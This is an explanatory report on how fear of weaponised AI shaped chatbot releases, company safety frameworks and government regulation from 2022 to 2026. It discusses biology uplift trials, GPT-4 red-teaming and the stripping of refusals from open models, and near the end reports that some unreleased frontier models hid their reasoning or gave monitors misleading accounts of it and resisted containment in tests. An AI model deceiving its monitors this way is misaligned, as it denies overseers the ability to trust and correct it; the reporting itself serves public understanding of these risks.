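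Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks, because so few people had finished the core three. They estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate suggests a modest benefit, but the range includes no benefit. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the completion rates, it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

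The low completion rates made the trial much less sensitive than you would expect with 153 participants. If chatbots doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would miss the effect almost two times in three, and it would miss a tripling about one time in four.

Specialists had expected a clearer result. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* On average, they predicted a success rate of 12 per cent without chatbots and 27 per cent with them. Both forecasts were much too high, but the ratio between them, 2.25, is within the trial's margin of error, so the forecasters may have been wrong mainly about how hard the work was.

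Practical skill was one obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. It found that the chatbots had often given incorrect advice, which was another obstacle, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger benefit, but nobody can infer its size from more accurate written advice, because the on-screen and laboratory results of 2025 differed so widely.

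SecureBio's scientists doubt that would-be attackers' inexperience will protect people for long. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports their argument, because more than half the beginners learned to grow cells without a chatbot. But fewer than 7 per cent of either group completed the core sequence, which is a reason for caution.

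### What this means for a real attack

AI companies have become more worried about their own models. In June 2025, OpenAI said it expected some successors to o3 to reach the "high" risk level for biology in its safety rules (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's internal trials of two 2025 models found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, but Zhang and colleagues note that such trials had as few as eight to ten participants. By September 2026, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest models would meaningfully help skilled people. These companies have the best access to their models, but a company can decide to prepare for a danger without having measured it.

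The laboratory trial is the closest of these studies to a real attack, but its conditions were easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Active Site provided a working laboratory, the necessary materials and legal permission, and the participants did not have to join the tasks into a complete process or release anything. However, a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, recruit someone with experience and use newer models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the organisers, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects, and calls for new trials every six months.

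The same essay urges researchers to start developing trials that measure how much AI helps experts. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more than students, but that trial tested written answers. The five worrying biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 all involved working scientists, and a trial with beginners does not represent them.

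## How AI companies changed their releases

By January 2024, when the first controlled tests appeared, AI companies had already released the chatbots that people feared in 2023 and written new safety rules for later ones. Company documents and reporting from the time give reasons for most of these decisions, but few of those reasons involve an attacker.

### Chatbots that companies held back or withdrew

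In 2020, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced a chatbot called Meena. It judged Meena too risky to release, according to a *New York Times* report that appears in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. In August 2022, Google gave consumers limited access to a later system, LaMDA, through a test app.

Axios' *Tech giants rush to put chatbot to work* (2023) attributes Google's caution to worries about accuracy, trustworthiness and bias. CNBC reported that Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, told employees the company ran much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up if it gave people wrong information. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) adds two commercial reasons. A chatbot's single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable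 if that answer were harmful or plagiarised. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team, thought the company lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation.

Some employees did worry that chatbots could be weaponised, though on a modest scale. Google's Responsible Innovation team had noted that chatbots could enable mass harassment online. Ethicists and other staff at Microsoft wrote in 2022 that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation. Both companies released their chatbots anyway.

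Meta took down the public demo of its Galactica model on 17 November 2022, after three days, because of an outcry over plausible but false output, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Meta had trained the model on 48 million scientific papers and advertised it as a tool for summarising research and writing scientific code. ChatGPT launched two weeks after the withdrawal, so the alarm that followed its launch cannot explain the decision. The model's code stayed available for anyone to use, as The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* pointed out. Meta would have had little reason to allow this if it had feared attackers.

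Anthropic delayed Claude in a more deliberate act of caution. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company trained the first version in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023, the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed, and Anthropic began to deploy it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller explanation on a podcast in February 2026, saying the company had worried that a release would start an arms race, NDTV reported. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the delay "very commercially expensive". His explanation fits the 2023 account, because a model far ahead of the public ones would have given competitors more reason to hurry. However, it came almost four years after the events and flatters a company that markets itself on safety.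 Amodei described a danger that other companies would rush, which might lead to misuse or loss of control. Once ChatGPT had started the race, Anthropic had much less reason to wait, and it had made no public promise to do so.

### OpenAI's case for early release

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its February 2023 statement on artificial general intelligence, OpenAI argued that releasing models early was itself a safety measure. It said that nobody can work out in advance how people will use a new AI system, and that most expert predictions about the field have been wrong. In its view, a company should therefore release weaker systems while the stakes are low and use what it learns from their failures to make stronger ones safer. OpenAI added that gradual release gives the public and lawmakers time to adjust, and that a developer that kept everything secret until it had a very powerful system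 would have only one chance to get the release right.

OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the disadvantages of release came to outweigh the benefits, and its first example of a disadvantage was "empowering malicious actors". OpenAI's policy therefore treated the fear of weaponised AI as a possible reason to stop a future release. But OpenAI did not say how it would decide that the disadvantages outweighed the benefits, so the condition did not commit it to anything.

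The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* objected that someone who wanted society to adapt would release one system, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned all they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February.

Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters with good track records how the timing and publicity of the launch might affect the race between developers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, they predicted that the launch would speed up the race less if OpenAI waited another six months or publicised it less. OpenAI described this kind of forecasting as experimental. It had already spent six months on safety work when it released the model in March.

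The argument for learning from release is still reasonable, since outside users find faults that a company's staff miss. But companies also have commercial reasons to release early. Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that OpenAI's technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, but that two years of public feedback had given it a real advantage. OpenAI may well have believed its argument, but releasing early does not confirm this, because a company interested only in winning customers would have done the same.

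### Google changes pace

ChatGPT's success did more to change Google's releases than any warning about AI. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that Google's whole agenda changed within nine days in December 2022. Chief executive Sundar Pichai decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had to win the support of the executives who reviewed new technology. One participant later told her staff that Walker had called AI the company's priority, asked for the executives' concerns and added, "Let's get in line."

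Google then created a fast-track review called the "Green Lane". The forum post *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI* quotes a *New York Times* report that Google proposed in an internal presentation to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. The LaMDA team was told in a memo seen by CNBC that a response to ChatGPT took precedence over other projects.

In March 2023, two Google reviewers recommended blocking the release of its chatbot, Bard, because they thought it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks, according to two people who spoke to *The New York Times*. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had added risks to the document. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March, the day before the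 pause letter. The company said it had limited the release because of the internal debates.

Microsoft was moving just as fast. Sam Schillace, an executive there, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. In mid-March, Microsoft laid off the rest of one of its main AI ethics teams, though it said hundreds of employees still worked on the subject.

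Much of this evidence comes from current and former employees, some of whom had lost the argument, but the presentation, the memo and the email support their account. *Cage match in valley 2* (2023) quotes the *New York Times* article, whose interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers also support it. The reporters found that fears of rogue chatbots and legal trouble had slowed the big companies, but that after ChatGPT "none of that mattered as much". Public alarm about AI was growing during these months, yet Google and Microsoft moved faster, which suggests that the alarm did not govern their releases.

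### Microsoft shortens Bing's conversations

One restriction from this period looks like a response to fear of weaponised AI. Microsoft capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot on 17 February 2023, one day after Roose's column mentioned a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes.

Microsoft had already reported on 15 February, in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, that in chats of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its intended tone. It suggested two causes. Very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the questions. The second cause fits McGregor's comparison of the chatbot to an improvising comedian. At the time, Microsoft was considering a tool that would let users start afresh more easily.

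Two days later, Microsoft limited Bing users to five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. After five turns, Bing cleared the conversation and the user had to start a new topic. Microsoft's announcement, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, repeated that very long chats could confuse the model. It added that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. It did not mention weapons, hacking or malicious users. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) linked the cap to incidents in which journalists and researchers had drawn emotional or confused replies from the chatbot, or had got it to disclose internal information.

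The bad publicity probably explains why the change was so fast and severe. In two days, Microsoft went from considering a reset tool to limiting conversations to five turns, a third of the length at which it had said the trouble began. Fear of attackers explains the change less well, because the cap would hardly have hindered them. A fraudster could request a phishing email in a single turn, and anyone could still hold ten five-turn conversations a day. A company worried about weapons would have blocked certain subjects or closed accounts.

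Users asked for longer chats, and within days of introducing the cap, Microsoft raised it to six turns per session and 60 per day, as it announced in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*. The limits reached 10 and 120 on 8 March, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023), and 20 and 200 by the end of the month, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). Both limits had quadrupled in six weeks, and the pause letter appeared during that period.

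### GPT-4's tests for help with weapons

Less than four weeks after Microsoft's cap, OpenAI launched GPT-4 with a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and safeguards. This time the company had tested whether the model would help people with weapons. The card listed 12 kinds of risk, including privacy, cyberattacks and the "proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons". More than 50 outside experts took part in the red-teaming and related work, including specialists in chemical, biological or nuclear risks.

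When the testers tried early versions of GPT-4 with few safeguards, they found that the model could produce public but hard-to-find information and explain it to non-experts. It could also comment on a user's plan for acquiring materials. OpenAI concluded that this might shorten an attacker's research, but noted that an attacker needs more than information.

Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do*, interviewed one of the testers, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had spent about 10 hours looking for anything that made GPT-4 much more dangerous than Google. She found the detailed, procedural answers "a little bit novel" but told him, "I didn't think it was that scary." Yong-Bee Lim, a specialist in weapons risks at another think tank, thought the model did not explain how to get from acquiring materials to the later scientific steps.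 Both views are expert impressions, because nobody had rigorously compared GPT-4 with other ways of finding the same information.

In response to the testing, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse more harmful requests, partly by using another copy of GPT-4 to grade its answers. The second copy received a request, the model's answer and a set of rules written by people, and classified the answer as, for example, a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or forbidden content. Training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and also for answering safe ones, since a model rewarded only for refusals would learn to refuse everything. OpenAI also trained programs to detect misuse by its customers. It admitted that the safeguards remained "brittle in some cases", and Europol soon found that they did not stop the criminal uses it had identified.

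This is good evidence that concern about weaponised AI changed a release, but the concern did not come from the public. OpenAI began recruiting the experts in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's launch and six months before Roose's column. OpenAI also said it had spent the six months on safety work partly because it was concerned that racing between developers would lower safety standards.

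### LLaMA and the dispute over open models

Safeguards like GPT-4's depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Meta tried to keep partial control of LLaMA, which it introduced on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers under a non-commercial licence, considered applications case by case, and said these limits were partly meant to prevent misuse. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download.

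Gaulkin asked what would happen if the version of GPT-4 without safeguards became public in the same way. John Burden, a researcher at Cambridge, replied, "Then all bets are off," and said that people with enough resources could train it further on chemistry or on the movements of a particular target. Ian Stewart, a specialist in weapons proliferation, was more worried about other developers, whose models might never have OpenAI's safeguards.

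Meta cited misuse as a reason for restricting access to LLaMA in February 2023. But in July, two months after the Statement on AI Risk, it published the weights of a stronger model, Llama 2, under a licence that let nearly all companies use it commercially. Meta argued that wide access would let more people find and fix the model's faults. It also had a commercial reason, since a good free model makes it harder for competitors to charge for theirs.

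On 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit, the nonprofit Mozilla published a joint statement by supporters of open models. They argued that public access and scrutiny make AI safer, and that tight control by a few companies is itself dangerous. Their opponents replied that anyone can remove a public model's refusals, as Gopal and colleagues had done with Llama 2.

Wrongly publishing a dangerous model is harder to correct than wrongly holding back a harmless one, because a company can quickly publish a model it has held back but can never recall one it has published. This favours delay when nobody knows what a model can do. The argument is weaker for a model like Llama 2, which had not been shown to add to what a search engine offered. It also leaves out the harm of concentrated power, which may be hard to undo too.

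Closed models make a company's motives hard to judge, a problem Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's weights, size and training methods, citing both competition and safety, so it is impossible to tell from the secrecy which reason mattered more.

### How a capability threshold works

In the second half of 2023, the leading companies began to promise safeguards for models they had not yet built. On 26 July, five days after some of these companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to support safety research and share good practice, though membership did not prevent any company from releasing a model.

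Anthropic went further on 19 September with its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Both rely on capability thresholds. Each company decides in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its existing safeguards, then tests for them as its models improve. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must add specified protections before continuing.

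| | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | OpenAI's framework, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Catastrophic misuse and early signs of autonomous behaviour | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomous behaviour |
| Example of a threshold | The model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook | The model lets someone with basic training in biology create a biological threat ("high" risk) |
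| What crossing it requires | Better protection against theft and misuse, and a pause in training if these are not ready | No release unless safeguards reduce the risk to "medium" |

If OpenAI's tests rated a new model "high" for biology, the company could train it to refuse dangerous questions, add a filter and test it again. OpenAI could release the model if the rating fell to "medium", but could only continue developing it if the rating stayed "high". A rating of "critical", the top level, would stop further development until safeguards reduced the risk.

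Weaponised AI was central to both documents, and Anthropic's comparison with a search engine or textbook tests how much risk a model adds beyond what those sources already pose. The documents followed a year of public alarm, but both companies were considering limits on AI development before the warnings of spring 2023. In February 2023, OpenAI called for public standards on when a developer should stop training a model or withdraw it from use. On 8 March, two weeks before the pause letter, Anthropic said it planned to make public commitments to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if they met safety standards. Public and political pressure may still have hurried the companies into writing such limits down.

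The companies had other reasons to publish rules, which reassure business customers and help persuade governments that an industry can regulate itself. OpenAI's framework also appeared a month after its board dismissed and then reinstated Altman, and the framework gave the board power to overrule the company's leaders on safety.

These rules could have constrained the companies more than anything else they did in 2023, because they specified in advance what would stop a release. They did not stop any releases that year, and Anthropic placed its existing models below the threshold for stronger safeguards. Each company wrote its own rules, judged its own test results and could change the rules later.

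### The frameworks from 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards for the first time, for a model called Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established that it did. It added programs that block conversations about making such weapons and tightened its protection against theft of the model's weights. OpenAI took similar steps in July, when it treated its new ChatGPT agent as "high" risk in biology as a precaution. The laboratory trial with beginners that summer found no clear benefit from chatbots at its core tasks. The companies were therefore acting on risks they could not rule out, which is how a precautionary rule should work, though it also leaves a lot to their judgement.

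Both companies also loosened their rules. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers its framework tracked. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready, arguing that a pause by one company would not help if others carried on. The pause letter had tried to remove this competitive pressure through a joint commitment.

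Fear of attackers has nevertheless limited the release of at least one important model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. The company wanted defenders to be able to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 for similar reasons, but there was much stronger evidence that Mythos Preview could help an attacker.

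By late 2026, the discussion inside the companies had moved towards loss of control. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

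The sources are mostly anonymous, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter than others do. But the companies did not dismiss the concern when they replied. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security work, and that it might hold back again even if that hurt the company.

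One option under debate is for companies to keep their strongest models for internal use. That would address the fear of 2023 well by keeping the models away from fraudsters and poisoners, but it would do much less about a model that its own makers cannot control. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills.

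## How governments and regulators responded

Italy was the only Western country to block ChatGPT in 2023, and its stated reasons were unrelated to weapons. The United States and Britain discussed weapons, but none of their actions that year changed a chatbot already in public use.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Liguori and Foco (2023) report in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* that the authority opened an urgent investigation after extensive media coverage of ChatGPT and a leak of users' data on 20 March.

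The Garante found that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. It also found that ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13, but without age checks they could still use ChatGPT and receive unsuitable answers. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy.

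On 11 April, the authority set nine conditions (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April before the service could return. It had to explain in a notice how it trained its models on personal data, and show users the notice before they registered. It had to let people object to this use of their data, and correct or erase false statements about themselves. It could no longer cite its contract with users to justify training on their data, and had to rely instead on their consent or on a "legitimate interest", which requires a company to weigh its needs against people's rights. It also had to ask users their age. The other two conditions, a plan for stricter age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines.

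ChatGPT became available again in Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis, let users keep their conversations out of training, and added a way for people to object (Chiara, 2025). It applied many of the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. One national regulator had therefore changed a leading chatbot for users in many countries within a month. The new age check was weak because it relied on the age users typed in.

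The Garante's order against ChatGPT came eight days after the pause letter, and some people connected the two. Scudiero (2023), in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, wrote that the authority had in effect adopted the call for a moratorium. But the letter's signatories asked laboratories to stop training stronger models, while the Garante let OpenAI restore the same model once it had added notices, forms and an age question. In February, seven weeks before the letter, the Garante had issued an order against Replika, a companion chatbot, with almost the same wording about age checks.

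News coverage helped to start the case against OpenAI, but by reporting a software fault rather than by frightening officials about attackers. The Garante's final decision, which imposed a fine of €15 million, traced the investigation to press reports about the fault of 20 March 2023 (Garante Privacy, 2024). The alleged violations included failing to report the leak to the Garante and failing to run the information campaign as ordered (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI had changed the service nearly three years earlier.

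### The American consumer inquiry and China's interim rules

In July 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information. The FTC wanted to know whether the company had handled personal data carelessly or harmed people through false statements that ChatGPT made about them. The demand also covered the March leak but did not mention weapons. In March, a campaign group whose founder had signed the pause letter had asked the FTC to halt new commercial releases of GPT-4. The FTC did not do so, and its inquiry produced no order against ChatGPT that year.

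China published interim rules for generative AI in the same month, and they took effect on 15 August. They prohibit output that undermines the socialist system, endangers national security, promotes terrorism or spreads false information. Any service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The ban on promoting terrorism covers what the public may read, and the rules do not discuss whether a chatbot could help someone build a weapon.

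These rules affected products. Baidu, a Chinese search company, had offered its chatbot Ernie to a limited group since March and opened it to everyone on 31 August, after official approval. But Chinese regulators had already issued rules on AI-generated media on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT launched. Economic competition made the 2023 rules milder. An April draft would have required all output to be true and accurate, but the final version asked providers to take effective steps towards accuracy, exempted research that companies do not offer to the public, and promised to encourage innovation.

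### The Senate hearings

The US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held a hearing on AI on 16 May 2023. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had drafted (Crowell & Moring, *Overview of the first U.S. Senate hearing*, 2023). The clip showed how easily someone could impersonate a senator. The concerns listed in ChatGPT's draft were the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and inequality (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023).

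Sam Altman told senators that people were anxious about how AI could change their lives and that government intervention "will be critical" (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*). He proposed an agency that would license the most capable models. When a senator asked where to set the threshold, Altman suggested models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

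Biological weapons were a minor subject at the subcommittee's hearing that day. The office of Senator Josh Hawley (2023), the subcommittee's senior Republican, put elections and companies' liability in the headline of its account. Blumenthal quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence might threaten humanity's existence, and said he supposed Altman had been thinking of jobs.

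Weapons were discussed much more at the hearing on 25 July, where Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified. Amodei said Anthropic had spent six months studying the misuse of biology with biosecurity experts, Fox News reported. He called this a medium-term risk and distinguished it from a longer-term risk to humanity's existence, according to The Washington Times (2023).

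Amodei testified that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. He said chatbots could already supply some of this knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably, and he saw a substantial risk that they would supply all of it within two to three years. He was right to compare chatbots with existing sources, but Anthropic did not publish its detailed results, so the senators had to trust his summary. His warning was reasonable as a forecast, but nobody has shown that it came true within that period. Anthropic did tighten its safeguards in that time, but only as a precaution.

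Blumenthal's account of what he was hearing about AI was one of the clearest signs that public fear had reached lawmakers. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), the Center for AI Policy's selection of quotations on global security risks, quotes him as saying that he had heard the word "scary" "again and again and again". He said that a science-fiction image held people's attention, that of a machine out of control, perhaps creating pandemic viruses by human design or by mistake. The fear he described combined weaponised AI with loss of control, as much of the news coverage had done.

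### Whether industry steered the hearings

Critics objected that the senators were learning about regulation from the companies they might regulate. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, described the May hearing as the first in a series meant to give industry leaders a forum. Four senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency, and Pillsbury, another law firm, noted that such positions echoed Altman's testimony. An executive who helps define which models are dangerous can also influence the definition in his company's favour.

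The witness list had some balance. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of OpenAI, also testified in May, as did an IBM executive who opposed a new agency. Two of the three July witnesses were academics, though both had signed the pause letter and shared Amodei's worry about advanced AI. GeekWire (2023) reported that Altman also wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. That would put the burden on OpenAI and spare small competitors, at least until they grew.

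OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is better evidence for the critics. In 2022 the company urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. About a week after asking the Senate for a licensing scheme that nobody had drafted, Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was nearly finished. He soon withdrew the remark. Congress did not create the licensing agency, so if the industry steered the senators, it influenced what they discussed more than what they enacted.

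### The White House commitments

Four days before the July hearing, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. They promised to test new models internally and externally before release, protect unreleased weights from theft, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and research harms such as bias.

The companies committed to test whether a model made it easier to develop or acquire biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and whether it could help with hacking. But the commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies could therefore leave every existing chatbot unchanged, and the government had no new penalty to impose if they broke their commitments.

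### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 turned part of this into a legal duty. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks:

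- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software weaknesses
- evading human control through deception

Two of these are forms of weaponised AI and the third is loss of control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

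The order used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make companies tell the government about their training plans for such models, how they protected the weights, and what their red-teaming had found. Until official testing guidance existed, the red-teaming results had to include any findings on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. These provisions did not allow the government to block a release.

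Officials could not know what a model would be able to do before it was trained, so the order used computing power as a provisional test. Companies had to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would take about 12 days to reach the model threshold at full speed, or about 29 days at a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed.

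Outside researchers have estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the rule was aimed at later models. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. Even the lower threshold would not have covered the drug-discovery program of 2022, which was far smaller and designed chemicals. Computing power is easy to measure, but it only roughly indicates how much a model could help an attacker.

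To make a physical attack harder, the order also told officials to develop standards for how companies that sell synthetic DNA should screen orders and customers for signs of danger. Agencies that fund biological research would then require their grant holders to buy from suppliers that followed the standards. Screening would help even if chatbots turned out to add nothing to the instructions an attacker might find in a library. The government did not yet know how far AI could help with weapons of mass destruction when it issued the order, which gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate the question and commissioned a study of biological risk from the National Academies.

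Biden's executive order on AI says that the "rapid speed" of AI progress compels the United States to lead. It lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security, but does not give public fear as a reason. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film and seen plenty more to worry about. This suggests that Biden was alarmed, but the film is about an AI that escapes control, and Reed said Biden might already have been concerned.

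Warnings from specialists probably mattered more. According to Politico, RAND's chief executive told staff that security agencies were deeply concerned about catastrophic risk from future AI and had asked for several analyses, which informed the order. If so, officials were already worried when they sought advice. RAND had not yet finished its controlled test of chatbots.

### The Bletchley summit

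The British government changed its approach more abruptly than any other. On 29 March 2023, it published a white paper that favoured light regulation by existing agencies and proposed no new AI law. On 7 June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety.

The Statement on AI Risk had appeared eight days earlier. Sunak had responded that reports comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war would worry people, and that he wanted to reassure them. This is unusually direct evidence that a head of government was responding to public alarm. But he had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and the account of that meeting mentions existential threats. He also had an economic and diplomatic ambition to make Britain the home of global AI safety regulation. The Statement may have determined the timing and theme of a meeting he had other reasons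 to hold.

In a speech on 26 October, Sunak said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that terrorists might use it. He added that he did not want to be alarmist and that people need not lose sleep over it. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed on 1 November, was less specific. It warned of serious, "even catastrophic" harm, whether deliberate or not, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, but did not use the word "weapon". China and the United States both signed, which would have been harder if the text had been more detailed.

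The declaration created no legal duties. On the second day, several governments and leading companies agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models for national security risks, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do such testing. The institute let the government examine models itself instead of relying on testimony like Amodei's, but only if companies granted access.

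### How general-purpose models entered the EU AI Act

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by use. Software that ranks job applicants was high-risk, for example, but software that filters spam was not. Language models did not fit this scheme because the same model can do both.

EU legislators were considering rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021, the Slovenian presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, suggested adding separate provisions for it to the AI Act. The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch and after more than a year of negotiations between governments. The position included duties for general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk uses.

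ChatGPT and the warnings that followed made the subject more urgent. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act published a response to the pause letter. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but agreed that very powerful AI needed political attention, and they promised rules designed for it. The Parliament's position in June included duties for developers of foundation models. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the Statement on AI Risk in her annual address.

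In November, however, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and preferred codes of conduct, partly to protect the competitiveness of European developers such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The compromise of 8 December placed basic duties on providers of all such models, such as documentation and a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

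Fear of weapons helped to shape this upper tier. One of the explanatory passages in the final law says that international approaches have identified a need to watch for deliberate misuse and for "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration. The passage then mentions lower barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The wording about weapons is close to that of a code of conduct that the G7 countries published on 30 October 2023, which in turn resembles the White House commitments. This language had passed from one document to the next within months. It influenced which dangers developers of general-purpose models must look for, although the EU law already covered those models when the language was added.

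### What prompted each response

| Response in 2023 | Stated reason | Are weapons named? | Did it change a chatbot already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order, March | Breaches of privacy law and no age checks | No | Yes |
| Senate hearings, May and July | The need for rules on AI | Yes, especially in July | No |
| FTC inquiry, July | Possible harm to consumers | No | No |
| White House commitments, July | Safety, security and trust in new models | Yes | No |
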